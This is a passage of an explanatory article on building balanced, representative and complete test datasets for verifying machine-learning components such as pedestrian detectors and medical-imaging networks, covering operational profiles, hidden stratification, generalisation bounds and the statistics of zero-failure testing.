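# Balanced and representative test datasets for verifying machine-learning components in safety-critical software

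## What a test dataset is asked to show about a safety-critical component

A test dataset is a collection of examples with known correct answers. Engineers run these examples through a finished machine-learning component, the part of a software system whose behaviour is learned from data, and count the errors. In an automatic braking system, the component may be a neural network that marks pedestrians in camera images, while the sensors, brakes, ordinary control software and driver make up the rest of the system. Software is safety-critical when its failure can injure or kill people.

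An error count for a safety-critical component means little unless the reader knows how much of the test dataset shows night or rain, and which kinds of road it covers. A pedestrian detector can score very well on a million images of sunny streets and fail on the few hundred that show wet streets after dark. Balanced and representative datasets are two ways of setting the shares of such conditions, and in most cases a dataset cannot be both.

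### Why reading the code is not enough

In commercial aviation, developers of conventional software document its requirements, connect each function to one of them, and show by testing that the software meets it, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. A reviewer can find the lines of code that handle a failed sensor, compare them with the requirement, and reason about inputs that nobody has tested.

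A learned component has no lines of code that spell out how to recognise a wheelchair user. Its developers choose a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and a training program changes those numbers until the function's outputs agree with the labels on a set of examples. A reviewer can check the training program, which is ordinary code, but the same code may produce a network that recognises wheelchair users or one that misses them. The two networks differ in their numbers, and a reviewer cannot tell by reading the numbers which network is which.

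Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, rail and car industries, conclude that software design standards in their current form do not apply to learned software. They point out that data, rather than instructions, essentially determine what a learned component does, and that learning algorithms are stochastic, whereas classical ones are essentially deterministic. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, draws a similar conclusion about ARP4754A, the standard for developing aircraft systems, and DO-178, the standard for aircraft software. Under both standards, development starts from requirements, whereas for a learned component it starts from data.

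Even a reviewer who could read the numbers would lack a precise specification to compare them with. Delseny and colleagues illustrate this by trying to specify "pedestrian". The Merriam-Webster definition, "a person going on foot", leaves out people in wheelchairs. Specifying "person" instead leads to the dictionary's definition, "human", which is no more help to a programmer. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), a survey of ways to gain confidence in learned components, gives a harder example. Someone who walks astride a bicycle may count as a pedestrian or a cyclist, and two people labelling the same image may well disagree.

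*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York, uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and what they manage to write down. Its pedestrian-detector example shows how far engineers can narrow that gap. The vehicle-level requirement is that the detector shall identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. Engineers then turn this into testable requirements for the learned component. The box drawn around a pedestrian may exceed the smallest possible box by no more than 10 per cent in any dimension, and the component shall identify a person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Further requirements cover lighting and the person's pose. Whether the measured accuracy reaches 0.93 still depends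 on the people and streets that engineers choose for the test.

The labelled examples in a dataset express part of what the engineers want the component to do. Delseny and colleagues therefore treat the dataset as part of the specification and require it to be just as correct, complete and consistent. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the same shift in the car industry, where engineers have begun to regard data as a safety-critical artefact on a par with code. The examples kept for testing also supply evidence that the component does what the engineers want. Unlike code review, this evidence covers only the inputs in the dataset. Engineers have to infer from those inputs how the component will behave on the road, and the inference is only as good as how closely the dataset matches what the component meets there.

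### Training, validation and held-out test data

Developers usually divide their labelled data into three parts. The training program uses the training set to adjust the numbers inside the component. Developers use the validation set to compare candidate versions and to choose settings that training does not adjust, such as the size of the network. They keep the held-out test set out of training and tuning and use it only to measure the finished component. Abbaspour and colleagues add that developers of driving systems construct test sets to evaluate performance across different driving conditions, so the test set is not just a random share of the labelled data.

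Separating the training, validation and test sets guards against overfitting, in which a component performs well on the data used to develop it but poorly on new data. A network can in effect memorise its training images, so its score on them is not evidence of how it will perform on others. The validation set also becomes less reliable, though more slowly, because each time a developer picks the version with the best validation score, the choice favours versions that happen to suit those particular images.

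Hawkins and colleagues split the held-out data in two. The development team uses "internal test data" to judge its own work. Once the team considers the component fit for release, the component is tested on "verification data" whose contents the developers do not know. The contents are hidden because developers who learn that the component fails on one image can add that image to the training set and find a version that gets it right, without fixing the wider class of failure. The people who collect verification data should look for realistic ways to break the component, including conditions that rarely occur together in data from normal driving, such as fog, rain, ice on the road, high beams, and a vehicle approaching on the wrong side.

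A dataset full of hard cases is good at exposing weaknesses, but the component's raw error rate on it will be higher than in ordinary use, perhaps much higher. Readers can interpret that rate only if they know how the dataset relates to the conditions of use, and describing that relationship requires some terminology.

### Words for the conditions of use and the contents of a dataset

The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which the component's designers intend it to work safely, such as urban and rural roads in one country, by day and night, in any weather except snow. The 2025 aviation preprint notes that the car industry applies the term to the whole system, whereas EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, applies it only to the learned component and uses "operational domain" for the system. Here the term has EASA's meaning.

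An operating scenario is one combination of conditions within the ODD, such as night, rain and an urban road. Papers also call it a slice, stratum, subgroup or cell. The operational profile is the probability of each operating scenario or input in real use, which the ODD does not specify. Two taxi fleets with the same ODD can have quite different profiles if one works mainly at night.

A dataset is representative when each scenario makes up the same share of the data as it does of real use. It is balanced when each scenario has a comparable number of cases, however rare it is in use. It is complete when every relevant scenario, or every required combination of conditions, appears in it. A dataset can be both representative and balanced only if all scenarios are about equally common, which they are not on real roads. Completeness is compatible with either property but guarantees little by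 itself, since a single image of a rainy night is enough to cover that combination.

The literature does not use these terms consistently, so the meanings given here are a choice. Usage is most consistent for "representative". Delseny and colleagues define it as statisticians do, by similar proportions in the sample and the population, and conclude that nobody can show a sample is representative without knowing how the population is distributed. The *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023), from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), calls the same property "uniformity", which a newcomer could easily take to mean equal shares.

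"Balanced" causes more confusion. In much of machine learning it refers to classes, the categories that a component has to tell apart. A balanced set of road images, for example, has as many trucks as buses. Hawkins and colleagues warn that such a set can still be badly unbalanced in other features. Their example is a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure, which hospitals would use for both men and women although 93.6 per cent of its training data came from male patients. FutureLearn's *Machine Learning Data Sets*, a University of York course page for beginners, first defines balance as the absence of bias, and a few paragraphs later describes a class-balanced set as one with equal numbers of each class. A dataset with equal numbers of pedestrians and cars, all photographed at noon, is balanced by class but cannot show how well a detector works at night.

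"Complete" also has a broader sense than the one adopted here. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* uses it to cover how samples are distributed across the whole domain of use, which brings it close to "representative". A set of animal pictures in which each species always appears against the same background would not be complete in this sense. In the same survey, "balanced" describes the makeup of the dataset itself, without comparing it to the world. AIST's "coverage" requires enough data for every situation, not just some. EASA writes "completeness/representativeness" as a single item and lists it among the main challenges for the data used to train and verify a component.

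The difference between the properties matters in practice, as AIST shows with the example of snow in Tokyo, which falls on one or two days a year. A developer of a self-driving car may need far more snow images than that frequency would give, because misreading a traffic light in the snow can kill someone. A Tokyo shop that forecasts its sales may do better with snowy days at their true frequency, since giving them extra weight can make the forecast less accurate for the rest of the year.

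Aggregate accuracy is the share of correct outputs over a whole test set, with no breakdown by scenario. Failure probability is the chance that the component gives a wrong output on an input drawn from the operational profile. Aggregate accuracy indicates failure probability only to the extent that the test set is representative. Performance is stable if it stays within its required limits across scenarios, places and time, and after retraining or small changes to the input. AIST uses "stability" more narrowly, to mean that the component behaves as expected on inputs absent from its training dataset.

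Finally, distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a component and the data it receives in use. An obvious example is a car intended for Britain whose dataset contains German road signs. Hawkins and colleagues give a subtler example of a medical system for British hospitals whose developers gathered their data in the United States, where patients, policies and equipment all differ.

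### An invented example: two pedestrian detectors

The numbers in this example are invented. A car maker must choose between two pedestrian detectors, A and B, for a braking system whose operational design domain (ODD) contains four operating scenarios. The operational profile gives each scenario's share of the pedestrians the car meets. The miss rate is the percentage of pedestrians the detector fails to mark. The example treats the miss rates as exactly known, although a real test would give each a margin of error.

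| | Share of use | Detector A misses | Detector B misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 70% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Rainy day | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Clear night | 12% | 5% | 5% |
| Rainy night | 3% | 20% | 30% |
| **Use-weighted miss rate** | | **2.2%** | **2.15%** |
| **Equal-weighted miss rate** | | **7%** | **9.4%** |
| **Worst scenario** | | **20%** | **30%** |

The use-weighted miss rate multiplies the miss rate in each scenario by that scenario's share of use and adds up the products. If *p* stands for a scenario's share and *m* for its miss rate, the figure is the sum of *p* × *m* over all scenarios. For detector A:

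0.70 × 1% + 0.15 × 2% + 0.12 × 5% + 0.03 × 20% = 0.7% + 0.3% + 0.6% + 0.6% = 2.2%

If a missed pedestrian is the only error that counts, this is the detector's failure probability. The equal-weighted rate is the average of the four miss rates, (1 + 2 + 5 + 20) ÷ 4 = 7 per cent. The remaining figure is the highest rate in the column.

Detector B is slightly better than A by the use-weighted rate, missing 215 of 10,000 pedestrians compared with A's 220. A is much better by the equal-weighted rate and in the worst scenario. B misses 35 fewer pedestrians than A on clear days but 30 more on rainy nights. Rainy nights account for 3 per cent of the pedestrians but 27 per cent of A's misses and 42 per cent of B's.

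B's narrow lead also depends on the operational profile. B is better by half a percentage point on clear days and A by ten points on rainy nights, so B stays ahead only while clear days are more than twenty times as common as rainy nights. That holds when their shares are 70 and 3 per cent. If the shares were 69 and 4 per cent, a change well within the error of many weather and traffic estimates, A would lead with 2.39 per cent against about 2.45 for B.

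Aggregate accuracy can change with the test set even when the detector stays the same. Detector A finds 97.8 per cent of the pedestrians in a representative set and 93 per cent in a balanced one. If the test team filmed mostly on fine afternoons, and the set was 90 per cent clear day, 5 per cent rainy day, 4 per cent clear night and 1 per cent rainy night, A's score would rise to 98.6 per cent. A team can avoid this problem by recording its results by scenario. It can then compute all three figures from any of the three datasets, provided that each scenario has enough cases to give a reliable miss rate.

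The calculations do not use the size of the training set. Every number in the table would be the same if A had been trained on one million images and B on ten million. More training data may well lower a miss rate, but developers can only find out whether it did, and in which scenario, by testing.

All three figures also omit some things that matter for safety. A detector that reported a pedestrian in every frame would have a miss rate of zero but make the car undrivable, so engineers must also limit false alarms. Hawkins and colleagues caution more generally against relying heavily on one measure, because this can produce systems that pass their acceptance criteria but behave in unintended ways. Some errors are also more harmful than others. Reading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less dangerous than reading it as 70, and a miss may do more harm on a wet road, where the car needs a longer distance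 to stop, than on a dry one.

### Four views of what the test can establish

Developers, researchers and regulators disagree about which of the figures should count and how far any of them can support a claim of safety. Their positions fall into four groups.

- A good average is enough: if a component scores high on a large held-out test set, above all after training on a great deal of data, it is fit for use.
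- Engineers should test in proportion to use, because the risk that the public actually runs is the failure probability under the operational profile; on this view the car maker should pick B.
- Engineers should test every scenario to a minimum standard, so that no surplus on clear days can pay for failures on rainy nights; with a limit of 10 per cent per scenario, both A and B would fail.
- No dataset suffices alone, however well its makers compose it, and the case for safety also needs evidence from elsewhere, such as the design of the surrounding system and monitoring of the component in use.

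## Judging a component by average accuracy or by the amount of training data

Engineers who accept a component on its average accuracy have sound mathematics behind them. Suppose a test team draws its cases at random from the conditions of use, makes each draw independently, and keeps the cases away from the developers. The error rate on those cases is then an unbiased estimate of the component's failure probability: if the team repeated the test many times with fresh cases, its results would centre on the true value. Hoeffding's bound, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how far a single test is likely to stray:

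P(|measured error rate − true error rate| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Here n is the number of test cases and ε is a margin the team chooses. With 10,000 cases, the right-hand side is 5 per cent when ε is 0.0136. A team that measures an error rate of 3 per cent can then state, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate lies between about 1.6 and 4.4 per cent.

Nothing in the formula depends on how the component works. It applies to a network with a billion adjustable numbers as well as to a ten-line program, which is a real advantage when nobody can check the network by reading it. More certainty is expensive, though. To halve the margin, the team needs four times as many cases, and a margin of 0.1 percentage points takes about 1.8 million. (Hoeffding's bound is cautious when errors are rare, and other formulas then give narrower margins.)

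Delseny and colleagues treat the error rate on a dataset as a good approximation of the true error rate only if the cases are drawn independently and from the distribution that matters. Both conditions are harder to meet with real driving data than in theory. For example, thirty consecutive video frames of one pedestrian are much closer to one independent draw than to thirty, so a test set of 10,000 frames may contain only a few hundred independent cases.

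A high average may also carry over to conditions that the test left out. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They tested each model on held-out images from the same source as its training set and on images from a different source. When they plotted one score against the other, on axes that stretch the differences near 0 and 100 per cent, the points fell close to a straight line.

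For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the line fitted the results on a newly gathered test set with an R² of 0.997, where 1 means that every point lies on the line. For 162 models that classified satellite images, R² was 0.984. The satellite result especially strengthens the case for averages, because the second score was each model's accuracy in the region of the world where it did worst, on images taken three or more years after the training images.

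The models often lost a good deal of accuracy when the source of the images changed, but the better model on familiar images was nearly always the better one on the others. The line therefore helps a car maker choose between two detectors, but it does not give the probability that either will fail in conditions where nobody has tested them.

The same experiments support using more training data. Miller and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1 to 80 per cent of its training images. Adding images of the same kind improved accuracy on familiar data, and accuracy on the shifted data rose along the same line.

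### Which pedestrians detectors miss

A precise average does not show where the errors fall. The MLEAP consortium's *MLEAP Final Report* (2024), a study that Airbus Protect and two partners carried out for EASA, asks what an accuracy of 95 per cent means and how the errors in the other 5 per cent of cases are distributed. Hoeffding's margin is also wider for part of a test set than for the whole. If 300 of 10,000 random cases show rainy nights, the margin for those 300 is about 7.8 percentage points.

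Recent tests of object detectors illustrate how uneven the errors can be. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving video. Three were from YOLO, a widely used family of networks that find all the objects in an image in one pass. Without training the detectors further, the researchers then tested them on detecting cars, buses, trucks and people in fog, rain, snow and night images from another dataset, ACDC.

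Their measure, mAP50, runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. A box around an object counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. At night the score was up to 62.9 per cent lower than in clear weather, which would reduce a score of 0.50 to 0.19. DETR, the detector that degraded most overall, kept an average of 69 per cent of its clear-weather score across the adverse conditions.

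Darkness may not explain the whole drop. The clear images and the night images came from different datasets, so the cameras, streets and labelling practices may also have differed, and Mahin and colleagues had no clear-weather images from ACDC to separate these effects. Some of the counts are also small, with 23 buses in the fog images and 22 trucks in the night images. And a company that sells cars for night driving would presumably train its detector on some night images. The experiment still illustrates the risk of relying on an average. A team that tested only on clear images would have seen only the clear-weather score, and a hundred times as many clear images would only have made that score more precise.

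In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) avoided the change of dataset by comparing groups of pedestrians within one collection. They ran eight detectors, including recent YOLO versions, on 34,720 street images from 31 European cities. The images contained 194,909 pedestrians with labelled body joints, which a program used to work out each person's posture. At a common confidence threshold, the detectors missed 22.5 per cent of the pedestrians on average. The table gives the average gaps between groups at the same threshold.

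| Group that detectors missed more often | Comparison group | Gap in miss rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Legs straight and together | Legs apart or a knee bent | 6.8 |
| Elbows straight | An elbow bent | 4.9 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3.0 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 |
| A hip, knee or ankle hidden | Same joint visible | 21.1 |
| A shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden | Same joint visible | 12.2 |
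| An eye, ear or the nose hidden | Same feature visible | 4.7 |

Several of these groups matter for braking. People with their legs together are usually standing still, perhaps waiting to cross, while people seen from the side are often crossing in front of the car. Parked cars hide hips, knees and ankles. These groups are also not rare, as 39 per cent of the pedestrians had their legs together and 31 per cent appeared from the side. Calculated from the shares and the gap, the average miss rate is about 27 per cent for people with their legs together and 20 per cent for the rest. The gaps kept the same direction when Khoshkdahan and colleagues looked only at people who appeared large in the image, so the difficulty of seeing distant people does not fully explain them.

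The study also contains evidence in favour of the average. Detectors with lower overall miss rates generally had smaller gaps, and the best of them, Cascade R-CNN, missed 5.6 per cent of pedestrians and had the smallest gaps of all. There are exceptions. The larger YOLO version missed 18.9 per cent overall and an older detector, MGAN, missed 41.9 per cent, yet the gap by leg position was 12.1 percentage points for YOLO and 10.5 for MGAN. YOLO still missed fewer people than MGAN in both groups. A buyer who chose it for its average would have done better by everyone, but would not have known that it missed people with their legs together almost twice as often as the others. (The same confidence setting may produce many false alarms in one detector and few in another, so the comparison between detectors is rougher than the comparison between groups.)

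Researchers studied age and appearance before posture. According to Khoshkdahan and colleagues' summary of the earlier work, Brandao found in 2019 that detectors missed children roughly 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. In the same year, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern reported 2.8 per cent lower precision in low light for people with darker skin. In 2025, Li and colleagues found a miss rate 1.19 per cent higher for women than for men, and stronger biases at night. They had fewer than 5,000 hand-labelled pedestrians in each dataset, so a difference as small as the one between men and women is hard to distinguish from chance.

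For some groups, a test team has no miss rate to compare. It cannot calculate one for children unless the labels show who is a child. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which presents a thermal-image detector for young pedestrians, claims that the common datasets have no age labels and often under-represent the young, but it gives no count. A review, *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (2025), describes the detection of people with mobility aids as underexplored. Wheelchair users, whom the dictionary's definition of "pedestrian" leaves out, may therefore be missing from the test results as well.

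### Hidden stratification in medical images

Sometimes nobody has labelled the group that a component gets wrong. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Their best-known example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which can kill a patient who goes untreated. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray.

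A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a network trained on a public dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays to recognise 14 conditions. Many of the cases of pneumothorax (collapsed lung) that the network had missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then recorded whether a drain was present for every pneumothorax in the test set.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.87 for pneumothorax as a whole, close to the figure in earlier published work, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. In the group with drains, 90 per cent of the network's positive findings were correct, compared with 60 per cent in the group without.

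Drains were present in 80 per cent of the pneumothorax cases in the test set. The overall figure therefore mostly reflected patients whose collapsed lung a doctor had already found and treated, while the network would be most useful for patients whose condition nobody had noticed. A larger random sample from the same archive would not have helped, because Hoeffding's bound would have guaranteed an accurate estimate only of the network's average performance on that archive, not of its performance in an emergency department full of untreated patients.

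The study's second example is a network for detecting hip fractures at the Royal Adelaide Hospital, which had an overall AUC of 0.994. It found 98.1 per cent of 643 fractures but only 90 per cent of the subtle ones and 91.1 per cent of those in the cervical region, the neck of the thigh bone. The researchers found both differences statistically significant, but the result for subtle fractures is based on just 38 cases, of which the network missed about four.

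A gap like this does not always matter to patients. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, a third network had an AUC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought the difference was unlikely to have clinical consequences, because the disease is rarely urgent or unexpected. Deciding which gaps are dangerous requires medical knowledge as well as accuracy figures.

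Medical researchers still run into this problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures do not always correspond to the metadata developers have for each image. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) also points out that breaking results down by age, sex or hospital will miss a group that the records do not identify. In the pneumothorax case, the identifying information was visible in every image but absent from the labels.

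### Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy elsewhere?

A defender of average accuracy can accept these gaps and still argue that the component with the best average is usually the best choice for each group. The main evidence for this is the linear trends that Miller and colleagues found. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) lists several benchmark papers that reported a similar correlation before them.

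More recent evidence supports the argument when the change is in image quality. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) reports tests on copies of familiar images degraded by noise, altered brightness or coarse pixels. Accuracy on the familiar images was usually the best predictor of accuracy on the degraded copies. When the object classes changed instead, models with similar accuracy on familiar images had widely different results, and that accuracy was a weak and inconsistent predictor.

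Miller and colleagues had found exceptions themselves. One was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from breast cancer patients at several hospitals, which models must classify by whether they contain tumour. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. Among models with 95 per cent accuracy on hospitals in their training data, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than chance, to 95 per cent. The wide spread remained after the researchers averaged each type of model over ten training runs. A buyer who knew only the accuracy on the original hospitals could not have told which models would work at the new one.

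The chest drain example suggests how the relationship could even reverse. If one network relies on the drain more heavily than another, it will be more accurate on an archive where most cases have drains but less accurate on untreated patients, for whom accuracy matters most. Researchers call a cue like the drain a spurious correlation, because it accompanies the condition in the data without being a sign of it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on shifted data negative. It also proves conditions under which a simple linear classifier must have a large error on shifted data.

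Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, then asked whether such reversals were hidden in the benchmarks that had produced straight lines. They trained 1,800 models to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones, using images from four sources, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Accuracy on the familiar sources and accuracy on the new one had a correlation of 0.86, on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers then had a program search for a large subset of the new images with the lowest possible correlation. It found 55,000 images, 77 per cent of the total, for which the correlation was −0.60, meaning that models that did better on the familiar sources tended to do worse on these images.

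One objection is that a program that searches for a bad subset will find one, so Salaudeen and colleagues took several precautions. They used one group of models to choose the images and a separate group to measure the correlation. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets and was near zero on subsets of the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. The search also found much smaller subsets on some benchmarks. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation had 250 of 3,929 images.

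The reversed subsets also made some sense to a human reader. In wildlife camera photographs, the subset included partly hidden bobcats in infrared, while the images outside it included bobcats in daylight at the centre of the frame. In the first version of their paper, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that the positive correlation is "often" a product of lumping different images together. They changed this to "can be" in the conference version, which fits the mixed results better.

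The correlation therefore seems fairly dependable for some shifts that affect all images in much the same way, such as a change in brightness, although Miller and colleagues found that added random noise disrupted it. It is much less dependable when a component relies on a cue that is present in one group and absent in another. The score on familiar data does not show which situation applies. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods that estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data and found the same weakness. The methods failed on datasets whose subgroups carried strong spurious correlations, but did not fail in this way when the subgroups were ordinary categories of object.

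Measuring worst-group accuracy on familiar data may not be enough either. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for studying data that come from several sources, reports no strong correlation between a model's worst-group accuracy on familiar data and its worst-group accuracy on data where the link between source and label had changed. That result comes from only five training runs, so it is only a reason to be cautious about relying on the measure.

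### Counting training examples

The size of a training set gives no information about which operating scenarios it covers. Parthasarathy and Johansson (2020), in *Does the dataset meet your expectations?*, use the example of a pedestrian detector trained only on motorway traffic. However many images the developers collect, few will show a residential street or a school zone, where the car is most likely to encounter pedestrians.

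They demonstrated the point with a collection of simple drawings of circles and squares. They first specified that a good collection should contain shapes from 30 to 120 pixels across, in any position on a 128-pixel canvas and over a wide range of brightness. They then measured the actual collection and found that nearly all the shapes were large, bright and in the middle. For each property, at least 40 per cent of the combined range of values appeared either in the specification or in the data, but not in both. Networks trained on 50,000 of these drawings still scored above 97 per cent on 10,000 separate validation images. Another 50,000 drawings from the same source would have contained hardly any small shapes near the corners, and a validation set from that source would not have revealed the shortage.

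Theorists have tried to get a guarantee from the training set, without a held-out test. They have proved results, known as generalisation bounds, that with high probability the true error is no larger than the error on the training examples plus a margin. A useful margin is much harder to find than in Hoeffding's case, where the team chooses the component before drawing the test cases, because a generalisation bound has to hold for every function that the training program might have chosen. The margin grows with the variety of those functions.

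Delseny and colleagues work through a classic bound on the margin by which a model's error rate can exceed its training error. The bound uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures the variety of functions a model can represent. They put the VC dimension of a small network with 301 adjustable numbers at 301. The main part of the margin is proportional to √(VC/N), where N is the number of training examples. If the constant of proportionality is 1, a deep network with a VC dimension of 100,000 would need about 10¹⁵ examples for a margin of 0.00001. A camera recording 30 frames a second would take roughly a million years to collect them. With a more realistic one million examples, the same term is 0.32, which would allow an error rate 32 percentage points above the training error and make the guarantee useless for a braking system.

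Tighter bounds exist, and the MLEAP consortium tried several on aviation tasks, including transcribing air traffic control speech, spotting damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. For networks of moderate size, some bounds were precise enough to give confidence that performance on the test set would carry over to new data. For deep networks, the results were inconclusive. The consortium also warns that some theoretical measures based on the size of a network's parameters are negatively correlated with how well the network does on new data. Even a tight bound would apply only to new cases from the same distribution as the training data, so it would not cover driving in school zones if the data contained none.

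Miller and colleagues found that training networks on larger subsets of CIFAR-10 improved their accuracy on both familiar and shifted data. But the same linear relationship between the two accuracies held as the training sets grew. To change that relationship, developers may have to change the mix of training examples rather than add more of the same kind.

Experiments with Waterbirds, a standard research dataset, show how much the mixture can matter. Most of its water birds appear against water and most of its land birds against land, so a network can do well on average by looking at the background. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026), a network given ordinary training was right only 57.3 per cent of the time in its worst group, not much better than guessing between two kinds of bird. Kumar then made a small fixed change to each training image and noted which of the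 network's answers flipped. Flips were far more common among birds on the unexpected background, and giving the images that caused them more weight in training raised accuracy in the worst group to 80.8 per cent, with no new images. When human labels were used to identify the groups instead, it reached 85.8 per cent.

Changing the mixture of training data can improve a model on some inputs and make it worse on others. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes an experiment with two vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The researchers trained them further on sets in which between 0 and 100 per cent of the images contained misleading cues. As that share rose, both models improved on images with misleading cues, including kinds of cue absent from the further training, but got worse on ordinary images. A developer who adds night scenes to a detector's training set therefore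 ought to check that the detector still works by day.

Rebalancing does not always help. The MLEAP consortium tried two remedies for unbalanced data on its collision-avoidance network, and neither clearly improved performance on new cases. None of these experiments compared a detector given a million more clear-day images with the same detector given a few thousand more rainy-night images, which is the comparison a car maker would most like to see. The evidence for adding missing scenarios comes from laboratory tasks, such as those using bird photographs, and from the poor results of detectors trained without bad-weather data.

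Developers who change the mixture also need enough rare cases to judge whether the change worked. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares several methods for correcting networks that rely on misleading cues. In all but one of its datasets, each minority group had only two images, so few that a network could get both right by luck. The corrected networks scored considerably higher in validation than in the final test, and for the more complicated cues, the wrong settings sometimes had the better validation scores.

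## Testing in proportion to how the component will be used

The network for detecting collapsed lungs scored well because most of the cases in its test set were patients whom doctors had already treated. One remedy is to keep using the average score, but to choose or weight the test cases to match how the component will be used. Engineers who favour this remedy regard reliability as a property of a component in a particular use.

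The idea comes from conventional software, for which the software engineer John Musa set out the operational profile in 1993 to quantify how people will use a program. A word processor whose only fault is in its printing code never fails for someone who never prints, but it may fail daily for someone who does. In *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025) similarly define reliability as the ability of a system to perform its intended function without failure over a specified period and under specified conditions.

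An operational test estimates how often a program will fail in use, while a debug test looks for faults to fix. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) argue in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* that testing a neural network is meaningless without considering where it will operate. That seems too strong for debug testing, since if a self-driving car misses a wheelchair user, developers can learn from that wherever the car will be used. But it holds for any claim about how often the component will fail.

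### The failure probability of a component in one use

The failure probability F is the use-weighted sum from the example of the two detectors. With k operating scenarios, it is

F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

where w is a scenario's share of use and f is the component's failure rate in it. Suppose that a taxi fleet installs detectors A and B and works mostly at night, so that it meets 20 per cent of its pedestrians on clear days, 5 per cent on rainy days, 60 per cent on clear nights and 15 per cent on rainy nights. A's failure probability rises from 2.2 to 6.3 per cent and B's from 2.15 to 7.7 per cent. Nobody has changed either detector, but the fleet should choose A where the ordinary car maker, on this view, should choose B.

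A test team can estimate F by drawing cases at random from real use, or by testing each scenario separately and applying the weights afterwards. Either way, the cases within each scenario have to be typical of it. If the team films rainy nights only on well-lit high streets, its estimate of the failure rate on rainy nights will be wrong, and applying the weights won't correct it.

### How many cases without a failure

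Suppose that a team wants to claim that F is below some limit p. If F were exactly p, a randomly drawn case would pass with probability 1 − p, and n independent cases would all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim the limit with 95 per cent confidence, the team needs enough cases that a component at or above the limit would get through all of them at most 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

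The approximation works because ln 0.05 is nearly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For a limit of 0.001, or one failure in a thousand, the exact answer is 2,995 cases, whereas Hoeffding's bound required 1.8 million for a margin of the same size. The zero-failure rule needs far fewer cases because it gives only an upper limit, and only when the component makes no mistakes.

Allowing for one failure takes about 4,740 cases for the same limit, and allowing for two takes about 6,300. The team has to decide before the test how many failures to allow, because a team that keeps adding cases until the results meet the limit has more than a 5 per cent chance of passing a bad component. Developers also cannot fix a failure and claim the limit from the same 2,995 cases, because those cases are then no longer held-out test data.

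The rule often rejects good components. A component with a true failure probability of 0.0005, half the limit, has only about a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 cases without a failure. One with a failure probability of one-tenth of the limit still fails the test about one time in four.

Pedestrian detectors are nowhere near passing such a test on single images. At the average miss rate that Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured, a sample of 20 people would almost always include a miss. A braking system gets many looks at the same person, however, and an engineer may define a failure as missing someone for the whole approach. The definition has to come before the arithmetic. (For limits far below 0.001, the number of cases soon exceeds what anyone can collect.)

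### Frames from the same drive

The rule counts independent cases, and critics of operational testing can fairly object that frames from one drive are not independent. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for the loss:

effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

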